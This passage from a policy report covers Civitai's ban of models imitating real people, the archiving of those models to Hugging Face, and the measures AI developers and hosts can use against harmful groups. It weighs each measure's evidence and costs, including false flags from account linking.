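In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned AI models that imitate real people. It cited pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Its card processor stopped serving it on 23 May, LA Weekly reported. Tensor.Art, another large host, soon restricted models of celebrities as well, again under pressure from payment firms.

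Users had time to organise a joint effort to preserve the models. They downloaded them and put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes. Nobody needed to lead this effort, because saving files is an additive task that volunteers can divide among themselves. Hawkins and colleagues had found about 34,000 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai in late 2024, so the saved models amount to roughly one in seven, though other archives held more.

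The files survive, but people may use them less. Anyone could find a model of a film star on Civitai with one search, whereas finding an archived copy takes some knowledge of where to look. The ban probably put off casual users, as the loss of PayPal did with booters, but there is no count of downloads before and after to confirm this. Losing the celebrity models would not have affected most of the abuse that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan, which targeted private individuals.

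### What AI developers and model hosts can do

Developers and hosts can raise the effort and risk for casual members without making arrests. The evidence for their measures is mostly indirect.

| Measure | How it might slow a loose group | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and quick repair of jailbreaks | Makes shared tricks stop working | Fairly good: forum members complained that jailbreaks soon failed | Refuses some legitimate requests, such as from security testers |
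| Linking related accounts | Removes a group instead of one member | Weak: bans show detection, not what the group did next | Closer monitoring, and errors against people who organise lawfully |
| Sharing threat information between companies | Makes it harder to switch providers | Indirect: domain companies and search engines helped against booters | A mistake at one company can follow a person to others |
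| Identity checks for sensitive uses | Puts off casual users and makes bans last | Indirect: most PayPal customers of vDOS did not switch to Bitcoin | Loss of anonymity, and exclusion of people without accepted documents |
| Rules at model-hosting sites | Makes harmful models harder to find | Mixed: users re-uploaded models after Civitai's ban | Loss of lawful models and speech |

Linking accounts is the measure aimed most directly at groups, and also the one most likely to catch lawful activists. A system might look for many accounts that make similar requests about the same target in the same week. Five hundred residents who ask a chatbot to help them object to a data centre would fit that description. Suppose that a service has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom belong to a harmful collective. If its system detects 90% of the members and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users, it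 would flag 900 members and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about 8% of the flagged users would belong to the collective. Staff could correct many of the errors, but only by reading private conversations.

These numbers are invented, but they are a good reason to use links between accounts only after finding other evidence of harm. An investigator who starts from one account that has built malicious software and looks for others that share its code or payment details will flag far fewer bystanders than one who searches for coordination in general. Police faced the same problem after the user database of the booter LizardStresser leaked. British officers visited about 50 people who had registered with it, although registering is not an offence in the UK. A warning was proportionate to such weak evidence, but a permanent ban from several AI services, based on information that one company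 passed to the others, would not be.

Identity checks would probably reduce casual misuse but do little against people who share or steal accounts, as members of Storm-2139 did with Microsoft customers' accounts. They also place the greatest burden on people who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. Limiting checks to a few sensitive capabilities, such as advanced hacking help, would spare most activists.

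Hosts have most of the influence over open-weight models, and they could act first against the few large packagers of uncensored versions. The booter market was similarly concentrated, with ten suppliers handling 97% of the automated orders that Vu and colleagues recorded at seized sites. But hosts also make political judgements. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that made Xi Jinping sing, citing the software's ban on "political purposes", while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Payment firms are even less accountable, because users of a site cannot appeal to its card processor.

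Developers could make their own measures much easier to judge by publishing what happens after they ban a group. Vu and colleagues checked when booters came back and found that the typical revived booter returned within a day. A developer could similarly report how many linked accounts reappeared within a month, how many banned users appealed, and how many appeals succeeded.
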